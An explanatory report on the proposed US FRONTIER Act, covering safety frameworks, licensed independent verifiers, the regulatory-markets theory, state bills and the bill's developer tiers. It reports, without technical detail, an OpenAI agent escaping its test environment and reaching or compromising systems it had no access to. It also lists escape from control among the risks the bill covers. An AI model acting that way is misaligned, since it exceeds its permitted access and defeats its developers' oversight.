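# The FRONTIER Act and independent verification of frontier AI

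## What is the FRONTIER Act, and how did it come about?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would set federal safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, and Congress has not passed it. Every company that trains such a model would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. Larger companies would also have to write and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year, and the very largest would have to accept continuing assessment by private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, and it would bar the states from making some rules of their own.

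Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Four other members joined them: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The House referred the bill that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction, according to *US HB9925* (2026) on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee for commerce, manufacturing and trade. Neither has a leadership role on the committee, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

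### Frameworks, audits and licensed verification

The AI industry uses "frontier" to mean the leading edge of AI development. The sponsors' text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Any later training by the same developer counts toward that total. A foundation model is a general-purpose system trained on a broad body of data that people can use for many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots and coding agents.

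A safety framework is a developer's written rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. The bill calls it a "frontier AI framework" and limits it to catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. In its framework, a company would name the abilities it considers dangerous and explain how it tests for them and what it does when a model has one. It would also describe how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

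Suppose a company's framework states that it will hold back any model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon until its safeguards block that help. If the company assesses itself, its own staff run the tests, read the results and decide whether to hold the model back. An outside auditor would check whether the staff followed the framework, and could pass a company that ran weak tests as promised. A licensed verifier would have to judge whether the tests and safeguards were good enough. The bill's standard for that judgment is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government would grant and revoke verifiers' licenses, but would ordinarily leave the judgment to the verifier.

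The bill layers these checks according to the size of the company. The system would still depend on self-assessment, since both auditors and verifiers would start from a framework that the company wrote. The bill calls a licensed verifier an "independent verification organization", or IVO.

### Federal law in mid-2026

When the sponsors introduced the bill, no federal statute required a frontier developer to publish a framework, report an incident or let in an auditor. The closest thing to a federal rule was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly report from Washington, describes it as voluntary. Developers may give government agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, and classified benchmarks of hacking ability determine which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorize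 any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. California and New York had gone further by enacting frontier safety laws in 2025, and in May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed the first state bill to require yearly outside audits.

Obernolte and Trahan responded to the order within days in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the Bloomberg Government op-ed that accompanied their first draft. They called the 30-day review an important step and said many people were asking "whether our laws can keep up". This was a fairly mild case against relying on voluntary measures, and Houchin made a stronger one in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the press release for the bill from Obernolte's office, she pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment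 that week and reached systems it was never supposed to access. She argued that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

Houchin named no company, but her description fits an incident for which OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during an evaluation. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published a technical timeline of the incident on 27 July, and Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another firm, Modal. The episode is mixed evidence for a reporting law. The public learned of it without one, but no federal AI law specified what OpenAI had to disclose, to whom, or how soon. An arrangement for lending models to the government before release also does little about an accident during a company's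 own tests.

Besides reducing danger, the sponsors wanted one national standard in place of differing state laws. That had been Houchin's main theme in June, when she warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". These two aims explain why the bill both adds federal duties and takes powers away from the states.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The bill began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, two days after the executive order. The four members who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act supported the draft from the start. A discussion draft has no bill number and is not referred to a committee; its sponsors publish it to collect comments, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte explained in *Obernolte,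 Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft had four titles:

- **Frontier AI governance:** safety frameworks, licensed verifiers, whistleblower protection and a three-year ban on state laws that regulate model development, along with heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI and a study of government pressure on AI platforms over speech.
- **Workforce:** AI education, better data on AI's effects on jobs, and disclosures about mass layoffs.
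- **Cybersecurity:** renewal of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, support for the maintainers of critical open-source software, and a report on the security of model weights and data centers.
- **Research, development and international cooperation:** testbeds, public data, a national research computing resource, research security and even liquid cooling.

The draft had a poor reception among those whose help its sponsors most needed. On the day of its release, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a House Democratic group, said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the organizations it had worked with thought the document could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. White House support was also doubtful. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted the White House's skepticism toward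 any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

Much of the opposition concerned state law. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the proposed limits on the states before the draft came out. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was friendlier to the effort but still wanted the states to lead. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, specifically praised the single federal standard that these critics disliked.

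### From 269 pages to 74

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a 74-page bill. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill does cover only that part, but the draft already contained legislative text for it, and the sponsors rewrote much of that text.

The sponsors kept the core of the first title but changed a great deal around it. The list of what a framework must cover is nearly word for word the same, as are the contents of the report that a developer must publish with each new model. They also kept licensed verifiers, the verifiers' broad immunity from lawsuits, and the test that weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.

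| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who checks that a developer follows its framework | Licensed verifier | Outside auditor, who needs no license |
| Who judges whether the framework is adequate | Licensed verifier, for large developers | Licensed verifier, for very large developers only |
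| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Emergency orders against a model | None | Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict it |
| Whistleblower protection | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
| Funding | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Registration fees, and no authorized appropriation |
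| Expiry | Three years for the main duties on developers, licensed verification and the limits on state law | None |

The bill is therefore narrower than the draft and in several respects stronger. It adds emergency powers, a register of large developers, and a requirement that those developers send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. It also sorts companies by revenue and AI spending, where the draft used revenue alone. Its limits on state law now cover three subjects instead of all model development, but they no longer lapse after three years. Peters credited input from researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), while Fathom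 (2026), the nonprofit that had promoted licensed verification, welcomed the bill without reservation.

Two of the omissions weaken the provisions that remain. The draft would have protected current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, and no contract could have waived that protection. The July bill relies on developers to report their own incidents. It also lets any member of the public, presumably including an engineer at the company, file a confidential report, but it gives that engineer no remedy if the employer finds out and retaliates.

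The second omission is the draft's support for the office that would run the scheme. The draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, into statute and given it a budget and special hiring powers. The July bill gives the work to a new Under Secretary instead. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, points out that the only basis for this post is a single line in the bill's definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for frameworks, for verifiers and for judging when a change to a model or a framework is significant. Congress could still supply money and staff through its ordinary spending bills, but this bill guarantees neither.

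The bill dropped the draft's workforce, cybersecurity and research titles, though other bills covered some of their contents. On 25 June, between the draft and the bill, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills with little or no dissent. Mintz's list includes bills on a national AI research resource, templates for documenting AI models, and AI education for schoolchildren, and the draft had a section on each. Another of the ten, H.R. 9363, would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its text (House Science Committee, 2026) places the center in section 5304 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, where the draft had put its own center. The sponsors probably dropped some sections because other bills already carried them. That would not explain why they dropped the whistleblower section, since none of the ten bills on Mintz's list is about whistleblowers.

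### The nine sections of the bill

Section 1 contains the title and section 2 the definitions, including the three tiers of developer and the meaning of catastrophic risk. Section 3 lists the rules the Under Secretary must write and allows the size thresholds to be raised. Section 4 sets out the disclosure duties, which cover frameworks, yearly compliance audits, reports on new models, incident reports and registration. Section 5, the longest in the bill, covers licensed verification, including the verifiers' licenses, access to the companies, reports and immunity from suit. Section 6 requires each tier of developer to also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Section 7 calls for a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, on whether a healthy and independent market in verifiers is forming. Section 8 sets out when the Secretary of Commerce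 could suspend or restrict a model, for how long, and how a developer could contest the order. Section 9 limits state law on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets.

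## Where did the idea of licensed private verifiers come from, and why did Fathom welcome the bill?

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes from a theory called "regulatory markets". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, introduced the model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* and then applied it to AI with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, which first appeared in December 2019, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private firms. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) developed the theory further, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published an updated version in 2026. By then Clark had co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers such a scheme would regulate.

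### The argument for regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield started from the view that controlling an advanced AI system is a technical problem comparable to building one, but far more money and talent go into building. They compared the US National Science Foundation's entire 2017 budget, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development that year. They admitted that the comparison was rough, and neither figure measures spending on regulation. They argued more directly that the officials who design rules for a new technology seldom have technical training, and that they work with written rules, investigations and fines, which change much more slowly than AI does. The later paper calls this the "technical deficit" of government.

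Industry has the expertise, but leaving regulation to industry creates what Hadfield and Clark call a "democratic deficit". Many decisions about AI are choices between values, such as how much risk to accept in return for a useful product. Their example is a 2021 report on AI bias from ISO, an international standards body. The report treats discrimination largely as a matter of statistics. Elsewhere in the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public.

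In a regulatory market, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop methods for achieving it and apply for licenses by showing that their methods work. Each company the government wants to regulate must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator whose clients don't achieve the outcome.

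Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not strictness. Each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its license, so none should be able to win clients by being lax, but one that invented a cheaper or less disruptive test would gain business. The prospect of profit would attract investors and engineers. The 2019 proposal suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could leave to become a start-up in this market. Officials would also have to watch only perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

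Their most relevant example for the FRONTIER Act concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license these companies on the general principle that the companies' work should justify high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to get better at making dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and add more specific requirements or numerical measures over time.

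This example shows a difficulty in the theory. A government can count car crashes, but it cannot usefully count biological attacks that AI made possible, because it hopes there will never be one. The "outcome" is therefore an expert opinion about how good someone's tests are. If experts cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one, private regulators can compete by being lax after all.

### What such a market needs

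Clark and Hadfield did not expect regulatory markets to work everywhere, and several of their conditions are hard to meet, including having enough customers. They warned that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, those companies will struggle to sustain several regulators, because each regulator needs more than one client and a real risk of losing them. Frontier AI may well fail this condition, since few companies can afford to train the largest models and the FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. With so few companies, governments would also lose the advantage of supervising ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. A global market, in which one regulator holds licenses from many governments, would help somewhat.

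A private regulator's clients must also be able to switch to another regulator. England and Wales have had something like a regulatory market for lawyers since a 2007 law, under which a government-appointed board approves and oversees the bodies that regulate legal professionals. Each of these bodies, of which there were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote, regulates on the basis of a professional title, so a solicitor who wanted the barristers' regulator would first have to qualify as a barrister. New kinds of legal business did well under this system, but the regulators changed little.

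Above all, the government must supervise the private regulators and be willing to punish them. The paper's main cautionary example is the credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay. From 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission built the ratings of approved agencies into its rules without directly overseeing the agencies. Borrowers paid for their own ratings, the commission shielded the agencies from lawsuits over accuracy, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. Even after the ratings of mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, so many financial rules relied on the agencies that a threat to withdraw their approval was hardly credible. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also have a legal shield, but the government could revoke their licenses.

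Clark and Hadfield drew a similar lesson from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety certification to Boeing employees and then barely checked their work. A government inquiry found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work at manufacturers, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. A separate verifier would avoid the conflict of interest that employees face when they judge their employer's product, but well-funded inspectors would still be needed, and the July bill authorizes no money for them.

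Clark and Hadfield found more encouragement in medical devices. Five countries, including the United States, accept a single inspection by an approved private auditor, whom the manufacturer pays. The program's officials observe some of these inspections. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that companies will use such a system when it spares them duplicate inspections, but not that devices became safer, which Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge. The governments also set the standards, sometimes in great detail, so the program is only a partial test of a theory about private regulators who invent their own methods.

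It is also uncertain who would enter the market. *Both eyes open* (2023), which presents a formal model of regulatory markets, asks whether staff would leave AI companies to start private regulators, and whether those start-ups could survive without an AI company buying them.

### Fathom and its voluntary version

Fathom, the nonprofit that turned this theory into legislation, began working on it around 2024. Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom and now runs it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who became a policy fellow at Fathom, helped come up with its proposal, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, or from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern". Its statement on the FRONTIER Act does not name the philanthropists.

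Fathom could still have an interest in the result despite the ban on corporate donations. When California legislators first considered its proposal, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the name then used for a verifier. Fathom had told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified, and that it was one of them. Fathom's later statements on the federal bill do not mention a plan to become a verifier.

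Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* traces the proposal to history, polling and months of meetings with experts. In Fathom's polls, 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, against 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. The historical examples included the time zones that North American railroads created in 1883 and the engineers' group that develops the internet's technical standards. Private governance succeeded in both cases, but neither involved an independent regulator that companies had to hire. Railroads wanted a common time because confusion over the time caused missed trains and collisions on their own lines. An AI developer gains much less from a judgment that its newest model is too dangerous to release.

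Fathom kept the theory's licensed private regulators but made a large change by letting developers decide whether to use them. A state would license "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, and a developer that earned a certificate from one would get "legal clarity" if someone sued it for negligence. Freedman gave two reasons for tying the scheme to tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Every state already has tort law, so a standard of care that one state defines can influence the others. Tort law also covers physical injury and property damage, which were among the most pressing concerns about AI.

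Some of this had a precedent in the original theory, in which Clark and Hadfield imagined that an industry group might start a voluntary version and later hand it to a public agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their work, also proposed private bodies that would operate alongside the existing legal system. That adds a second kind of competition, presumably because a developer that disliked all the private bodies could choose to face ordinary law instead.

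### SB 813 and the other state bills

California's SB 813 was the first serious attempt to enact Fathom's model, though legislators gradually removed most of the bill's distinctive features. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with Fathom as its official sponsor, California's term for the outside group behind a bill. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have approved multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) for three years at a time. The developer of an AI model certified by an MRO could have used the certificate as a defense against any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct.

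Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers of a letter supporting the bill. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity weakens a company's reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. They also pointed out that each MRO would audit its own independence and that the attorney general could not modify its plan. Lawyers for consumers and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The committee nevertheless approved it by 10 votes to 0. An amended version replaced the outright defense with a presumption, open to challenge in court, that the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill then stalled for the year.

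McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption, which answered the main objection about immunity but removed developers' main reason to volunteer. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The new version also renamed MROs "independent verification organizations" and created a state commission to approve them. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7. In the Assembly, the Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care and finance, and the final version dropped the commission too.

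Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of the bill on 9 September 2026. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for removing them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and in a lawsuit an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law therefore includes neither the original theory's requirement that developers buy verification nor the strong legal reward in Fathom's first version. It also does not set specific safety outcomes for AI systems, which was supposed to be the government's main job.

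The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) found that no California bill had yet become law with a requirement for independent AI audits, despite numerous attempts. Business groups had opposed one of the related bills, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. SB 813 and its companion AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, are an attempt to build that profession before requiring anyone to use it. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

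Two other states had acted earlier in 2026, both cautiously. Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia's governor signed SB 384 and HB 797 in April, after votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. The bills direct a legislative commission to study a framework for verifiers. The summary in LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a full framework, so legislators seem to have reduced the proposal to a study before passing it. In May the Connecticut legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot program, and Fathom called Connecticut the second state to advance its model. Fathom also asked Ohio legislators to support HB 628, another voluntary scheme. Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* reports that Wilson compared verification under the bill to a "green check" on a product. In June 2026, Fathom's list of successes did not include Ohio.

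*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called California's law "first-in-the-nation", which is accurate only if Connecticut's pilot does not count. More importantly for the federal bill, these state measures show that the idea is politically popular but provide almost no evidence about whether it works, because Virginia chose a study, Connecticut chose a pilot, and California may not have its criteria until 2028.

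### From a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one

By June 2026 Fathom no longer thought participation should be optional where the risks are catastrophic. It listed these risks in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, its response to the Great American AI Act draft, as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself. Fathom still described its model as opt-in, and would keep it voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage, where easier access to insurance, legal clarity and a market advantage could persuade companies to join.

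The FRONTIER Act covers only the part of that plan that deals with catastrophic risks. Its approach to mandatory verification is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than to anything Fathom had achieved in the states.

| | Regulatory markets theory | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire a verifier? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it is very large |
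| Who approves verifiers? | A government licensing agency | State attorney general | Government Operations Agency | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Why would a developer take part? | Legal duty | A defense against injury claims | An audit may help in court | Legal duty |

The bill also departs from the theory in who sets the requirements. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could write requirements for their clients and, if the government allowed it, collect fines. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could invent better tests, but it would be judging the developer's own framework. This resembles an older method that Hadfield and Clark call management-based regulation, in which a company plans how to handle its own risks and an outside body may have to approve the plan.

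In its statement of 23 July, Fathom gave reasons close to those in the original theory. Freedman argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so trying to write perfect, permanent rules would fail. Fathom praised the bill for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and for holding both developers and verifiers to it. It also liked that several licensed verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and that a verifier could lose its license if its judgments proved wrong in practice.

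That last safeguard is weaker for catastrophes than for most other harms. Accidents usually expose a bad inspector of cars or medical devices, but a bad verifier of frontier models could look competent for years. Incident reports and near misses would give the government some evidence, but probably not enough to compare verifiers. The government would have to test the verifiers' methods directly, which requires technical staff, and the scarcity of such staff was one reason for using private verifiers. Hadfield and Clark accepted that their model would reduce this problem but not remove it.

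Fathom had also been less sure about competition a few weeks earlier, in June. It treated the choice between a single verifier and a market of them as an open question, and wrote that "a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". Fathom did not explain why. One plausible reason is that a company that volunteers for verification wants a certificate that customers and courts will respect, so it has some reason to choose a demanding verifier, while a company that must be verified may just want to pass. In its July statement, Fathom nevertheless praised "a competitive market of independent verifiers" without mentioning its earlier doubt.

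Fathom did ask for one change, which it called a priority. It wanted the government to have more ways to act "upstream", by pushing a company to fix gaps in its safeguards early instead of waiting until a catastrophe is imminent. The request is substantial because a verifier's finding is of limited use if nobody can make the developer respond to it.

The headline of the statement called the bill "the First Federal Blueprint for Independent AI Verification", while the text below it said only "the most complete federal framework yet", which is more accurate. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft already contained licensed verifiers, as Fathom had written at the time, and there had been earlier federal proposals for evaluating AI models by other means. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, had also told the government's standards agency to develop guidance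 for auditing AI and required some developers to report their red-teaming results. The FRONTIER Act seems to be the first bill formally before Congress that would make the largest developers submit to federally licensed private verifiers.

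## Which models, companies and dangers does the bill cover?

The bill would apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company's revenue and AI spending would then determine its tier, which sets how much it would have to do. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines more narrowly than people do in everyday use.

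### What counts toward 10^26 operations

A developer would add up the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (more training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers or actions) or other substantial modification. A company that used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Running the finished model for customers does not count. The U.S. House text does not mention computing for abandoned experiments or for generating artificial training data, so the Under Secretary or a court would have to decide whether those count.

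The text is also unclear about companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that. The definition's total of operations includes "the original training run" but doesn't specify whose. However, a frontier developer is a company that "has trained" a frontier model or started to, and the start-up did almost none of this model's training. The more natural reading excludes the start-up, but the bill could have made this explicit.

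Few companies disclose their training compute, as a commentary on JD Supra noted in March 2026, so the number of models above the line has to be estimated. The most detailed projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI, estimated about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for 2027 range from about 10 models in a conservative scenario to about 80 in an aggressive one. These figures include only publicly known, notable models, and count all versions a developer builds from one original training run as a single model.

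Estimates for individual models can be just as uncertain. In a list compiled in mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated with fairly high confidence that Grok-3, the first model known to pass the threshold, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 operations. It estimated 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 but called that figure speculative, with a likely range from half to twice the threshold. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI often infers the amount of computing from a model's test scores. In checks against known amounts, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

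The government would have a similar problem with smaller companies. Only large developers would have to register, so the Under Secretary would have no list of the smaller ones that had crossed the bill's threshold and would mostly depend on them to come forward.

### The three tiers of developer

Every company above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It is a large frontier developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It is a very large frontier developer if, over the same period, it had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month.

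The spending test includes the costs of training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however a company accounts for them. The revenue test includes all sales, whether or not they involve AI, so Google's parent company and Meta would meet it with their advertising revenue alone.

The June draft had no spending test. It counted revenue over a single calendar year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A company with more than $500 million in revenue was a large frontier developer and needed a licensed verifier. Even the lowest tier had a floor of $50 million, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that none of the state laws had one. The table applies both versions to three invented companies and a real one, assuming each has trained a model above 10^26.

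| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with few sales | $40 million | $3 billion | Outside | Lowest tier only |
| Lab with a first product | $60 million | $3 billion | Outside, unless over $50 million came in one year | Large |
| Established but cheaper developer | $6 billion | $9 billion | Large, if over $500 million came in the last calendar year | Large |
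| Anthropic | Far above $5 billion | Very probably above $10 billion | Large | Very large |

Under the June draft, a research lab with rich investors and no customers could have trained a frontier model without having to meet any requirements. The sponsors fixed this in the July bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay cross-posted from the Canary Institute's website, calls the gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $32 billion and had a website of about 320 words. The essay predicts that the July bill would reveal what the company is doing. That seems optimistic, because a developer in the lowest tier would have to publish a report only when it released a model to others. Until then, it would have to tell the government about serious incidents but do little else. It would stay in that tier as long as its revenue was $50 million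 or less, however much it spent.

The established developer, with $6 billion in revenue, would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft. Under the July bill it would need only the yearly compliance audit, because its spending is $1 billion below the threshold. A company that learned to build equally capable models for less money would therefore have lighter oversight.

Anthropic passes the revenue test easily. Fortune reported that the company's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter alone. Its development spending is harder to calculate because published figures do not follow the bill's categories. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that money pays for answering customers' requests, which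 is not on the bill's list of development costs. But the bill also counts the salaries of the people who develop the models, and its 36-month window covers eleven other quarters, so Anthropic is very probably in the top tier.

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies, but doesn't name them. The most likely candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), the five US developers that Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) picked out for their computing resources. Another large technology company could join them by training a big enough model.

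A drafting problem could make the tiers easier to avoid. The bill adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so that a rich parent company cannot avoid a tier by using a small subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Such definitions usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, the bill would not count the revenue and spending of a parent that owns its AI lab directly. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the sponsors could fix the problem with a few words.

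### Foreign and open-weight developers

The bill has no exemption for foreign companies. It applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese company that sells American customers access to its model would probably be a frontier developer if it passed the computing threshold, but one that served only customers in China probably would not.

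It is less certain which tier a foreign company falls into. AI spending counts only if the company paid or incurred it in interstate or foreign commerce, and a Chinese developer could argue that its spending on wages and data centers in China doesn't qualify. The revenue test has no such limit, so a conglomerate like Alibaba would meet it easily. Smaller Chinese developers might not have enough revenue to reach the top tier. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American offices or assets would also be hard.

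Open-weight developers, which let anyone download a model's weights, would have the same duties as other developers, because the bill counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. But a developer that gives its best model away may earn little from it and so remain in a low tier, even though it cannot recall the weights after release and users can train away the safeguards. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. If such a model took less than 10^26 operations to train, the bill would not cover its developer at all.

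### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk under the bill is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the bill's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- **Help with weapons:** the model gives assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
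- **Act on its own:** with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Escape control:** the model evades the control of its developer or a user.

The definition covers the risk of future harm, so a developer would have to consider it before anyone was hurt. The bill does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, or who must be able to foresee it. A frontier model that escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, would pose a catastrophic risk only if harm on this scale could foreseeably follow. The developer might still have to report the escape as a critical safety incident.

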